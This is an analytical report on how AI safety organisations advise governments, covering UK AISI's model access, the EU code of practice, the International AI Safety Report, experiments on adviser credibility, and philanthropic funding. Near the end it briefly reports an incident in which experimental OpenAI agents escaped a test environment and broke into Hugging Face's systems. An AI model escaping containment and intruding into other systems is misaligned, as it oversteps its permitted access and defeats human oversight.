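The institute now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. A commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank, credits it with evaluating more than 30 advanced models and finding over a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI fixed them before release. The commentary's author holds a Google fellowship, but her favourable view is common. In April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

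UK AISI cannot compel companies to share anything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that this has put the institute's way of working, which centres on seeing models before release, under threat. In September, for example, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. UK AISI did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and credited its "trusted relationships" for such access, as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported.

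The Trump administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

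Three months earlier, the Ada Lovelace Institute had proposed a regulator that could demand access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when they did harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). It praised UK AISI's technical skill but thought its work was too far removed from any regulator that could act on its findings. The government has not gone that far. When Narayan announced plans for stronger protections in the autumn, the Ada Lovelace Institute's Nuala Polo said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that they contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers. Legal powers would protect UK AISI's access if a company changed its mind, at least for companies that want to sell in Britain. They might also make companies more guarded with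 the testers who now help them fix faults.

The institute's advice carries great weight inside government. On 29 November 2026 its directors sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a letter of advice, which was published the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham quoted it to a committee of MPs that afternoon. The directors believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could exceed people's ability to control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that existing safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham used the advice to support his plan for a G20 agreement on AI in 2027.

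A year earlier, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had stressed in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the institute's first public survey of AI capabilities was "not intended to make policy recommendations". The passages that Burnham quoted describe a danger and how sure the directors are of it, without recommending policy. But the warning suited a prime minister who was already seeking a leading role for Britain in AI safety, and officials who work for him cannot easily show that this did not affect their wording. Publishing the letter helps, because other experts can now dispute it.

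UK AISI is part of a government department and serves ministers first, and Parliament has found it harder to reach. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that a meeting it had requested was still unconfirmed after almost two months.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union has legal powers that Britain lacks. Its AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but leaves the detail to a code of practice. A company can sign the code and use it to show that it complies with the Act, or show this in another way. The people who drafted the code were therefore giving advice that regulators would use.

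Article 56 of the EU AI Act gives model providers a more direct role than outside experts in drawing up codes of practice. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, may invite providers to take part, whereas civil society groups, academics and other experts "may support the process". In practice, the office opened the work to nearly 1,000 participants in September 2024 and appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They wrote successive drafts, took comments on each and delivered the final code in July 2025.

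Several of them came from the circles that had shaped the British taskforce. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had sat on the taskforce's advisory board, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk, with Rajkumar as one of his vice-chairs. Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of the group on how companies should govern risk internally. An AI safety organisation that joined the process was one of a thousand participants, but if the Commission had picked a member of its staff as a chair, that person could help to write the text.

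Companies and campaigners both complained. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow the development of AI in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, objected that model providers got their own workshops with the chairs while other participants had much less chance to speak. Reporters Without Borders withdrew in 2025 because it thought the draft neglected the threat to reliable information.

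Complaints from both sides do not prove that a process was balanced. The companies' separate workshops were unequal treatment, even if the chairs needed to learn what developers could feasibly do. Reporters Without Borders had a different complaint, about which harms counted as systemic. The draft's main list favoured the dangers that AI safety organisations study, such as weapons and loss of control, and let companies decide whether to consider many risks to fundamental rights. This put campaigners for those rights at a disadvantage that more meeting time would not have fixed.

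### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also asked for a shared account of the science. Bengio chairs the resulting *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February 2026. Its writers are separate from the people whom governments choose.

More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU and the United Nations, nominate members of an expert advisory panel. The published list of nominators includes China but not the United States. Panel members give only technical feedback. A separate team of more than 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. The panel, senior scientific advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society then review a combined draft. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate" and jointly have full discretion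 over the content, while Bengio has ultimate responsibility. No government can strike out a sentence, whereas governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line.

This protects the writers from diplomatic bargaining. But governments have not committed themselves to the findings, and a minister who dislikes one can say the government never agreed to it. Bengio and colleagues say in a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported it.

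The report mostly presents disagreement as a range. For example, it says AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. This edition also draws on forecasts and scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the Forecasting Research Institute. A range usefully shows a minister that the question is open, but it doesn't show whether experts are evenly split or one disagrees with the rest.

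The report makes no policy recommendations. Its stated purpose is to synthesise evidence for decision-makers. Bengio and colleagues explain that the decisions are hard because governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. The reason for making no recommendations is probably also diplomatic, since China, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia could hardly all nominate experts to a body that recommended the same law to each of them.

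In Pielke's terms, the International AI Safety Report acts as an arbiter when it assesses what models can do, and comes closer to brokering when it surveys methods of managing risk. Its writers still choose which topics to cover. The 2026 edition focuses on risks that arise with the most capable systems and drops the first edition's treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, much as UK AISI's remit had narrowed a year before. Bengio and colleagues disclose the change near the front and refer readers to the UN's panel for broader concerns.

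AI safety organisations play a large part in the work. GovAI, CLTR and SaferAI, a French nonprofit, each supplied a writer and are also listed among the civil society reviewers. Their reviews were therefore not fully independent, though about 30 groups took part. Other contributors hold quite different views. Kapoor, one of the writers, and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, argue that AI is best understood as a "normal technology". Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the draft, but no writer is listed as an employee of any of them.

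The report also gives organisations far from Washington and London a way to inform governments there. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, is one of its writers, and Australia's Good Ancestors Policy reviewed it. Concordia would struggle to advise the US Congress directly, but American officials can read a report it helped write.

The report's reliance on British support remains a weak point. UK AISI shares the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, and the British Crown owns the copyright. The writers have discretion over the content, which is meant to keep the British government from influencing it, but the government could still stop paying for the staff. British ministers have also used the report. Kyle cited its first edition when he told the science committee in 2025 that models themselves might be dangerous.

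### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by a resolution of August 2025. The secretary-general proposes 40 experts after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot join. These rules address the complaint that developing countries once made about the climate panel. They also stop any one network from filling the seats, whereas the published process for Bengio's report has no express rule against this.

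A wider mandate has not brought universal acceptance. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, voted against the first members when the Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

The resolution calls for the panel to produce an annual summary that is relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". CEPA, in passing, describes the panel's recent output as a "set of principles and standards". If that is accurate, the panel has moved closer to recommending policy than its mandate suggests, and governments that supported it as a scientific body may object.

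### Mandate or reputation

CLTR and GovAI had no official standing in 2023. Ministers listened because they thought the two groups knew the subject, and could have stopped listening at any time. ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs British parliamentarians, is in the same position today. The UN panel, by contrast, gets almost all its authority from the General Assembly and has had little time to earn a reputation.

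The other three advisers needed both official backing and trust. The Commission chose the code's chairs for their expertise, but companies took the drafts seriously because the AI Act backed them. Governments commissioned Bengio's report but can ignore it, so its influence depends on whether officials trust the chair and the writers. The state funds UK AISI and gives it an audience in Downing Street. Companies give it access to their models because they trust it, but in September 2026 that trust was not enough to secure access once the White House objected.

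An AI safety organisation cannot give itself a mandate, but it can lend or lose staff to a body that has one. In Britain this achieved more than any briefing whose effects can be traced. However, the organisation gives up control. UK AISI staff are bound by strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, so a former employer may learn less about the government's thinking than it did as an outside adviser. It also cannot withdraw its people's work if ministers later use the institute for other purposes.

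## What makes policymakers believe an adviser?

An adviser without an official mandate depends on being believed. Political scientists and economists have run experiments on what makes people listen to an adviser, some with legislators and mayors and others with the general public. These experiments measured different outcomes. An official may open an email without believing it, or believe a briefing and still not support the bill, so evidence about attention is only weak evidence about belief or action.

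### Expert information and stories

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested advice on AI itself. In late 2021 they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office to receive expert information about AI, a story about it or, as a control, a description of the think tank. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on links to further material, webinar sign-ups and webinar attendance.

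Offices that received expert information engaged 28% more than the control group, and offices that received a story engaged 34% more. Schiff and Schiff concluded that the two worked equally well. These are relative increases, so if few control offices engaged, even a 34% rise would mean only a small number of extra clicks.

The near-tie is awkward for an adviser that relies on expertise, because a campaigner with a good story and no research would have got about as much attention. But facts still did better than a description of the organisation, so an introductory email should probably open with a finding and give credentials later. A click shows only that someone was curious. Expertise may matter more at the next stage, when an aide asks whether a claim is true or what a clause would do, but the experiment did not test this.

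The ethical framing drew as much interest as the economic one. According to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), a summary by the same researchers, this was true regardless of party. But the emails went out a year before ChatGPT appeared, when few politicians had a party line on AI to follow.

The same team went back to the legislators in December 2021 with a survey, which 129 of 7,355 answered. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff draw on the answers and on case studies of four debates over AI regulation in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They argue that legislators of both parties deferred to nonpartisan experts, especially academics, and that this helped to keep early AI laws bipartisan. The evidence is thin. Only about 2% of the legislators responded, and those who did were probably more interested in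 AI than the rest. The case studies cover only bills that became law, so they cannot show whether legislators also deferred to experts on bills that failed. The researchers also think that experts have since had less opportunity to influence legislators, as politicians tied AI to subjects on which the parties already disagreed and lobbyists became better coordinated.

### Two parties, two sets of papers

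An adviser who hopes to persuade both parties with research needs them to accept the same research. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined which scientific papers each side cites. It covered 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing documents, and 191,118 publications from 121 think tanks that lean clearly left or right, from 1995 to 2021. Only 5 to 6% of the cited papers were cited by both sides.

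That figure is low partly because a paper that only one document cites cannot be shared by both parties. To account for this, Furnas and his co-authors estimated the overlap they would see if party made no difference. They shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number each paper received and the number each party made. This produced an overlap of 12 to 13%, more than double the real one. A follow-up paper, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), used a somewhat different count and found an overlap of 6.7%, against an expected 14.1%. Computer science, which includes most AI research, had only 20 to 25% of the expected overlap, a lower share than most fields.

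The gap could mean that politicians pick the science that suits them, but some of it arises because the parties work on different problems. The House Energy and Commerce Committee tended to cite research on guns, abortion and e-cigarettes under Democratic control, and on insurance costs and opioids under Republican control. To remove this effect, the researchers paired documents from opposite sides that had nearly identical titles, and the gap was about as large as before. In one pair, on the minimum wage, the left-leaning Urban Institute cited work on who gains and loses income, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited work on lost jobs. The two documents cited 62 papers between them and had one in common.

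Both explanations are partly right, but "biased use" can come from the choice of topic alone. Each think tank looked at the consequences it cared about most, and neither had to misquote anything. Writers of persuasive documents also cite what they find useful, which may not be what changed anyone's mind. In committee documents, many of the citations come from witnesses, whom the majority largely chooses.

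The parties also differ in how much science they cite. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite any as those from Republican-controlled committees, and documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely as those from right-leaning ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, its documents contained an average of 196 more scientific citations over the next two-year Congress. One possible reason is that scientists lean Democratic and may study questions that interest Democrats.

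Whether policymakers believe an adviser also depends on trust. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people in and around government, including congressional staff, civil servants and lobbyists. Among Democrats, 44% completely trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 10% of Republicans. Including those with partial trust, the figures were 96% and 64%. Most of these Republicans are therefore open to scientific advice, but an AI safety organisation that relies on scientists' authority will start with less trust from them than from Democrats. Showing how a test worked may persuade them more than listing who signed the report.

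The few papers that both parties cite are older than the rest, cited more often by other scientists and less likely to be preprints. Think tank publications that draw on them receive 37% more citations from later policy documents (65% more for right-leaning think tanks and 26% more for left-leaning ones). Furnas and Wang stress that these are correlations, and careful authors may both choose better sources and write reports that others want to use. The pattern is still discouraging for advisers on AI, because much of the research that Tran and colleagues found in comments on AI rules was in preprints, and a paper about this year's models has had no time to become established.

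### What advocacy costs

Many scientists fear losing credibility if they recommend a policy. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether this happens in a 2014 experiment, described in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. More than 1,200 American adults read a biography of a fictional climate scientist and one Facebook post by him. The researchers varied how far the post went towards advocacy.

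*Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*, the 2017 announcement of the results, reports that five of the six statements did not harm the credibility of Wilson or his colleagues. The exception was a call to build more nuclear power stations, so what a scientist proposes may matter more than whether they propose anything. The announcement also reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings in a commentary but warned colleagues not to take them as a "green light" to say anything they liked. The participants were members of the public reading one post by a stranger, and an official who deals with the same adviser every month may react differently.

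Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, found that a different kind of advocacy damaged trust much more. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer Zhang recruited 4,260 American adults. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang compared the answers of the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump.

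Trump supporters who read about the endorsement thought *Nature* much less well informed. Their rating fell by 0.85 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread), more than twice the existing gap between them and Biden supporters. Their trust in the journal's impartiality fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Biden supporters' ratings hardly rose. Zhang also offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of the control group asked for the one from *Nature*, compared with about 23% of those who had seen the endorsement. There was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

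Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reran Zhang's analysis and confirmed the loss of trust in the journal. They found weaker evidence for the smaller fall Zhang reported in Trump supporters' trust in scientists generally. Zhang questioned people only once, straight after they read the message, so nobody knows how long either effect lasts.

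Zhang explains the difference from the earlier study using a scale Donner proposed, on which advocacy becomes riskier as it contains more of the speaker's own values and political tactics. Supporting a policy to cut emissions ranks lower on this scale than telling people how to vote. This explanation is plausible, but Wilson was also an unknown individual and *Nature* a famous institution, and hostility between the parties grew in the seven years between the studies. An experiment in which *Nature* recommended a climate policy would help to separate these possible causes. So would one in which it criticised Trump without endorsing Biden, which Zhang calls for.

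Trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement by *Nature* very unlikely as among those who were sure it had made one. People seem to punish partisanship most when they don't expect it. If so, an organisation known for its neutrality would lose more trust by endorsing a candidate than one that people already regard as partisan.

Such a loss is also easy to miss in an average. Across all 3,885 people, the average fall in how well informed they thought *Nature* was works out at about 0.27 standard deviations, a third of the fall among Trump supporters. If an AI safety organisation asked a mixed group of officials whether they trusted it and looked only at the average, it could miss that one party no longer trusted it.

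### Briefings to officials themselves

Officials are harder to recruit for experiments than the public, but some economists and political scientists have managed it. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with an association of Brazilian municipalities. At its convention, they invited a random 881 of the 1,818 mayors in their sample to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local instructor explained what several randomised trials of such letters had found. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities in the control group were using such reminders, and attending the session had raised the chance of using them by 10 percentage points.

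In a separate experiment, the same researchers let 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, bid for the results of studies on early childhood programmes. The officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see a result, and moved their estimates towards it, although about a quarter did not change their estimates. They gave more weight to larger studies, though less than statistical theory would justify. On average, they did not favour results that confirmed what they already thought.

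These are the most encouraging findings for anyone who hopes to advise with evidence, but the conditions were favourable. Reminder letters are cheap, they bring in money and no party opposes them. The association that invited the mayors is nonpartisan, and its members are the municipalities. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation from the same source, without the research, might have worked as well.

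Who delivers the information seems to matter a great deal. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two American state legislatures. In the first, in a southern state, legislators were briefed face to face on bills to help military veterans. Some heard from an advocate, a disabled veteran who was well known in the legislature, and others heard the same information from a member of the legislature's own staff. The researchers then recorded who co-sponsored each bill. The advocate's briefings had no detectable effect. The staffer's raised co-sponsorship by about 4 percentage points, after adjusting for the fact that he had by chance been assigned two of the more popular bills.

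The other three experiments took place in a northern state, where lobbyists for colleges emailed research on education funding to about 200 legislators and asked them to support it on Twitter. The emails had no measurable effect either. The same lobbyist tried in two successive years. Of the legislators who received the research both times, 1.2% posted in support, compared with 2.4% of those who never received it.

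Camp and colleagues conclude that nonpartisan staff may have a credibility advantage over outside advocates. But their direct comparison rests on one advocate and one staffer, who were assigned 24 and 29 legislators respectively, so personality may explain some of the difference. The staffer worked for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus, so he was not strictly neutral, but unlike the advocate he worked inside the institution. The result gives some support to placing experts in government, although a fellow in one senator's office serves that senator, and the other party may not trust the fellow as much.

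In a survey by Cruz, reported in *Unreliable yet influential*, about 300 Chilean politicians, from local councillors to members of Congress, rated how far a politician like themselves would trust various sources, on a scale from one to seven. Academics scored 5.9 and a government environmental agency 5.2. Interest groups scored lower, with 4.4 for the conservation group Oceana and 3.6 for the bankers' association. But when Cruz showed the politicians descriptions of invented policies and changed only the source, they were no less persuaded by the interest groups.

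The two studies may be compatible. Politicians risk nothing by agreeing with an imaginary policy in a private survey, but when they co-sponsor a real bill, they put their names to it and may have to defend it. They might therefore accept an interested group's argument and still want a safer source before they act on it. No experiment has tested this directly.

Cruz also included a housing group that did not exist, and it scored 5.0, not reliably different from the government agency. Politicians apparently do not distrust a group just because they have never heard of it. However, politicians on the left rated a bank workers' union a point higher than those on the right did, while those on the right rated the bankers higher. A new AI safety organisation may therefore start with some credibility on both sides and lose part of it once officials think they know which side it is on.

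Human advisers now also compete with AI. Penta Group, an advisory firm, surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, and 27% said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025. This put AI level with experts and web searches, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). An aide who asks a chatbot about a testing bill may get an organisation's findings without its name, or not get them at all.

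Experiments on the public suggest that people do not discount advice merely because an AI wrote it, but do if they suspect the AI of political bias. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read the same argument about a policy, such as geoengineering, and were told that an AI model wrote it, that a policy expert wrote it, or nothing about its author. The AI label did not make the argument less persuasive, though the researchers had deliberately chosen policies on which few people hold firm opinions. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT changed their minds less if they had been led to think it was politically biased.

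### What carries over to AI safety organisations

Of these findings, the warning about party politics probably applies best to AI safety organisations. *Nature* had a stronger reputation than any of them has, and it still lost much of one side's trust after a single endorsement. Zhang cautions that other kinds of organisation might fare differently, and an obscure group's endorsement may go unnoticed. But officials follow politics more closely than the public does, so they are more likely to hear of it.

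Recommending a policy looks safer, as long as the public does not already associate it with one party. That was true of most of Wilson's statements. It may no longer be true of compulsory testing of AI models or federal preemption (a national law that overrides state AI laws), and no experiment has measured what an adviser loses by supporting either.

The results on evidence apply less well to AI safety. Brazilian mayors responded to randomised trials of a policy that other governments had already tried. Nobody can run a trial of an AI catastrophe, and much of what AI safety organisations tell officials is forecasts, laboratory tests and arguments about systems that do not exist yet. If officials give more weight to larger studies, as the mayors did, they may give little to a forecast with no sample. Showing an official a model doing something dangerous is closer to the evidence used in these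 experiments than offering a probability of disaster.

The experiments also leave out most of the work that advisers consider important. Camp and colleagues studied bills that were already written, and they point out that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when staff are still choosing the provisions. An AI safety organisation that helps a committee define which models a law covers is working at that earlier stage, and a count of co-sponsors would not measure its success. Experiments with a few emails or one meeting also don't measure the effect of answering an aide's questions correctly for years. Cash and colleagues thought useful advice must have three qualities, and these studies mostly concern one of them, credibility. They barely examine whether officials thought the process behind the advice was fair.

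Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. In *More than Mere Access*, Furnas, LaPira and colleagues (2023) gave 436 congressional staffers an imaginary request and varied who made it, what they wanted and what evidence they offered. A researcher could repeat this with an AI safety organisation, an AI company and a university presenting the same test result, and tell half of the staffers who funded the work.

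## Who pays for the advice, and does the money bias it?

Coefficient Giving has funded many AI safety organisations. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. These totals do not show how much money supports advice to governments.

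*AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest from the summer of 2026, compares what the main funders give to AI safety:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
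| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |

With the smaller funders included, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the 2025 total. Many of the figures are best guesses, and the total includes some money twice because funders also give through one another. If the forecasts are right, Coefficient's share will fall to a little over half in 2026, even as its giving more than doubles.

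Some organisations that advise governments depend on Coefficient more than the field as a whole does. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data on AI progress, has advised the EU's AI Office. Its *Our funding* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, and Coefficient gave about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million listed, or 96%. The list leaves out what clients such as Google DeepMind pay for contract work. Good Ventures gave Horizon 99% of the foundation grants that Grantable found in tax filings for 2023. In 2021 Open Philanthropy added $42 million to CSET's original grant, and CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million.

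The shares are harder to work out for other organisations. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, nearly twice as much as the year before. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) names Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview as funders but does not give amounts. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI*, a copy of a grant record, lists $3.0 million from Coefficient in February 2025. That equals a quarter of GovAI's spending that year, but there may have been other grants. IAPS received $11.5 million from Coefficient over two years, according to Longterm Wiki. That is about $5.8 million a year, more than the 28-person Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) spent in 2025.

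### Four ways money could bias advice

Funders could bias advice by deciding which organisations exist or which subjects they study. They could also influence researchers' conclusions, or make staff wary of saying anything that might cost them the next grant.

There is plenty of evidence that funders decide which organisations exist. When Coefficient Giving thinks an organisation should exist and doesn't, it considers it "part of our jobs to help create it". It recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for a new research organisation called Resolution. It had earlier launched CSET in the same way, according to Good Ventures. The funder also influences which groups never grow. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures". Even if the staff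 of every funded organisation are sincere, officials will hear more from people who share the funder's outlook than they would if someone else had chosen which groups to fund.

The funder's money also fairly clearly tilts the field towards catastrophic risk. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) says that the vast majority of the AI work it funds aims to reduce that risk. When it was called Open Philanthropy, the funder observed in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that relatively few people in AI governance shared its focus, and it paid for scholarships, careers advice and organisations to increase their number. But its grantees also study other subjects. In 2025 GovAI studied how many tasks in American companies AI could affect and whether data centres are cheaper to build in the United Arab Emirates, and CSET says that questions from policymakers help to set its agenda.

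It is much harder to establish whether funders change researchers' conclusions. The best measurements come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) is a review for Cochrane, a network that pools the results of medical studies. It covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference.

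Those numbers do not carry over to AI policy, since a drug company profits from a good result and a philanthropic funder has no product on trial. The review still suggests that competent methods are not enough to prevent bias. Researchers can bias a result through reasonable-looking choices, such as which rival treatment to test a drug against. Someone measuring how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen can similarly compare it with a textbook or with no help at all. Testing for funding bias in AI policy would require funded and unfunded researchers to answer the same question. Even then, a difference might arise because Coefficient chooses people who already worry about AI, rather than because its money changes their minds.

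Self-censorship to protect the next grant leaves the least evidence, because nobody publishes what they cut. The conditions for it exist, though. *Request for Proposals*, a call for AI governance projects, offered grants that typically last one or two years, so grantees soon have to think about renewal. Coefficient has also sped up its decisions, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. A researcher who wants to criticise the funder's strategy may therefore know exactly whose opinion matters. Longer grants reduce the pressure. CSET's first grant ran for five years, and its director at the time, Dewey Murdick, said the funding freed researchers from short-term deliverables. An anonymous survey of grantees' staff could show how common such self-censorship is.

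### RAND and President Biden's executive order

The best-known dispute about this money concerns RAND. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study "potential risks from advanced AI" and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could decide how to spend both grants. Open Philanthropy had already funded CSET when Matheny was its founding director.

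On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. In December Politico reported, based partly on a recording of an internal RAND meeting, that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order, including these requirements.

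The same month, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that was setting up the US AI Safety Institute. They were concerned that NIST planned to fund outside research on AI safety without explaining how it would choose the recipients. They also complained that findings in the field were often self-referential and had not faced enough criticism from other experts. Press reports linked the letter to RAND.

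In October, RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, had already answered the charge about its funding. He said that the grants had no bearing on RAND's recommendations and that it had "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes".

The timing gives his denial some support. Jeff Alstott was circulating his plan for licensing advanced AI by 19 April, the month of the first grant, so the grant can hardly have given him the idea. RAND also didn't need the money to get a hearing at the White House, since Matheny and Alstott had both worked there under Biden. The executive order did not go as far as the licensing they recommended. To show that the funder had changed RAND's advice, a critic would need something like a draft that changed after the funder commented on it.

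But a rule against interfering in results does not answer the larger complaint, because Open Philanthropy had no need to influence anyone's analysis. It gave RAND, a respected institution, $15.5 million to work on the funder's priorities, under a leader who already shared many of them. An official who saw RAND's name on a briefing would probably think of its decades of work for the government, which has supplied most of its income, and might not realise that a philanthropist had paid for the work on this subject. The committee's complaint about the quality of the research is separate, and only outside review could settle it.

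### Arguments from a network map

Critics often point to the links between funders, organisations and people. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by $1 billion, as Roytburg reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with extinction risk and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

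Weiss-Blatt's account of the money fits the grant records, but Sacks' conclusion about public opinion needs more support than he gave it. He cited polls in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides the number of AI safety organisations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasise. If the donors had bought public opinion, the public would probably repeat their message.

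Open Philanthropy replied that leaders across the political spectrum recognised the risks and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. It did not address how much of the field relied on its money. But a month earlier, in an appeal for more funders, it had conceded that it and Good Ventures provided a large share of AI safety philanthropy and that other funders could "correct our blind spots".

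In October 2026 the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made the more specific accusation that effective altruists had exploited recent events in a "premeditated effort" to win support for slowing automated AI development. The events began that July, when experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some 1,300 employees of AI companies then signed an open letter asking the government for a slowdown. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation of the incident, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning.

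Much of its evidence consists of shared funders, past jobs, marriages and accounts on an effective altruism web forum, some of them more than ten years old. It included no replies from the people it named. Its strongest details concern Coxon. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X, from an account less than a week old. The general counsel of Encode AI, which had helped organise the open letter, was among the first to repost the announcement. Someone clearly planned the publicity, and a few people outside Anthropic may have known about it in advance. But this falls far short of showing that one network directed the letter, the investigation and the resignation. The incident itself was not in doubt, because OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed it.

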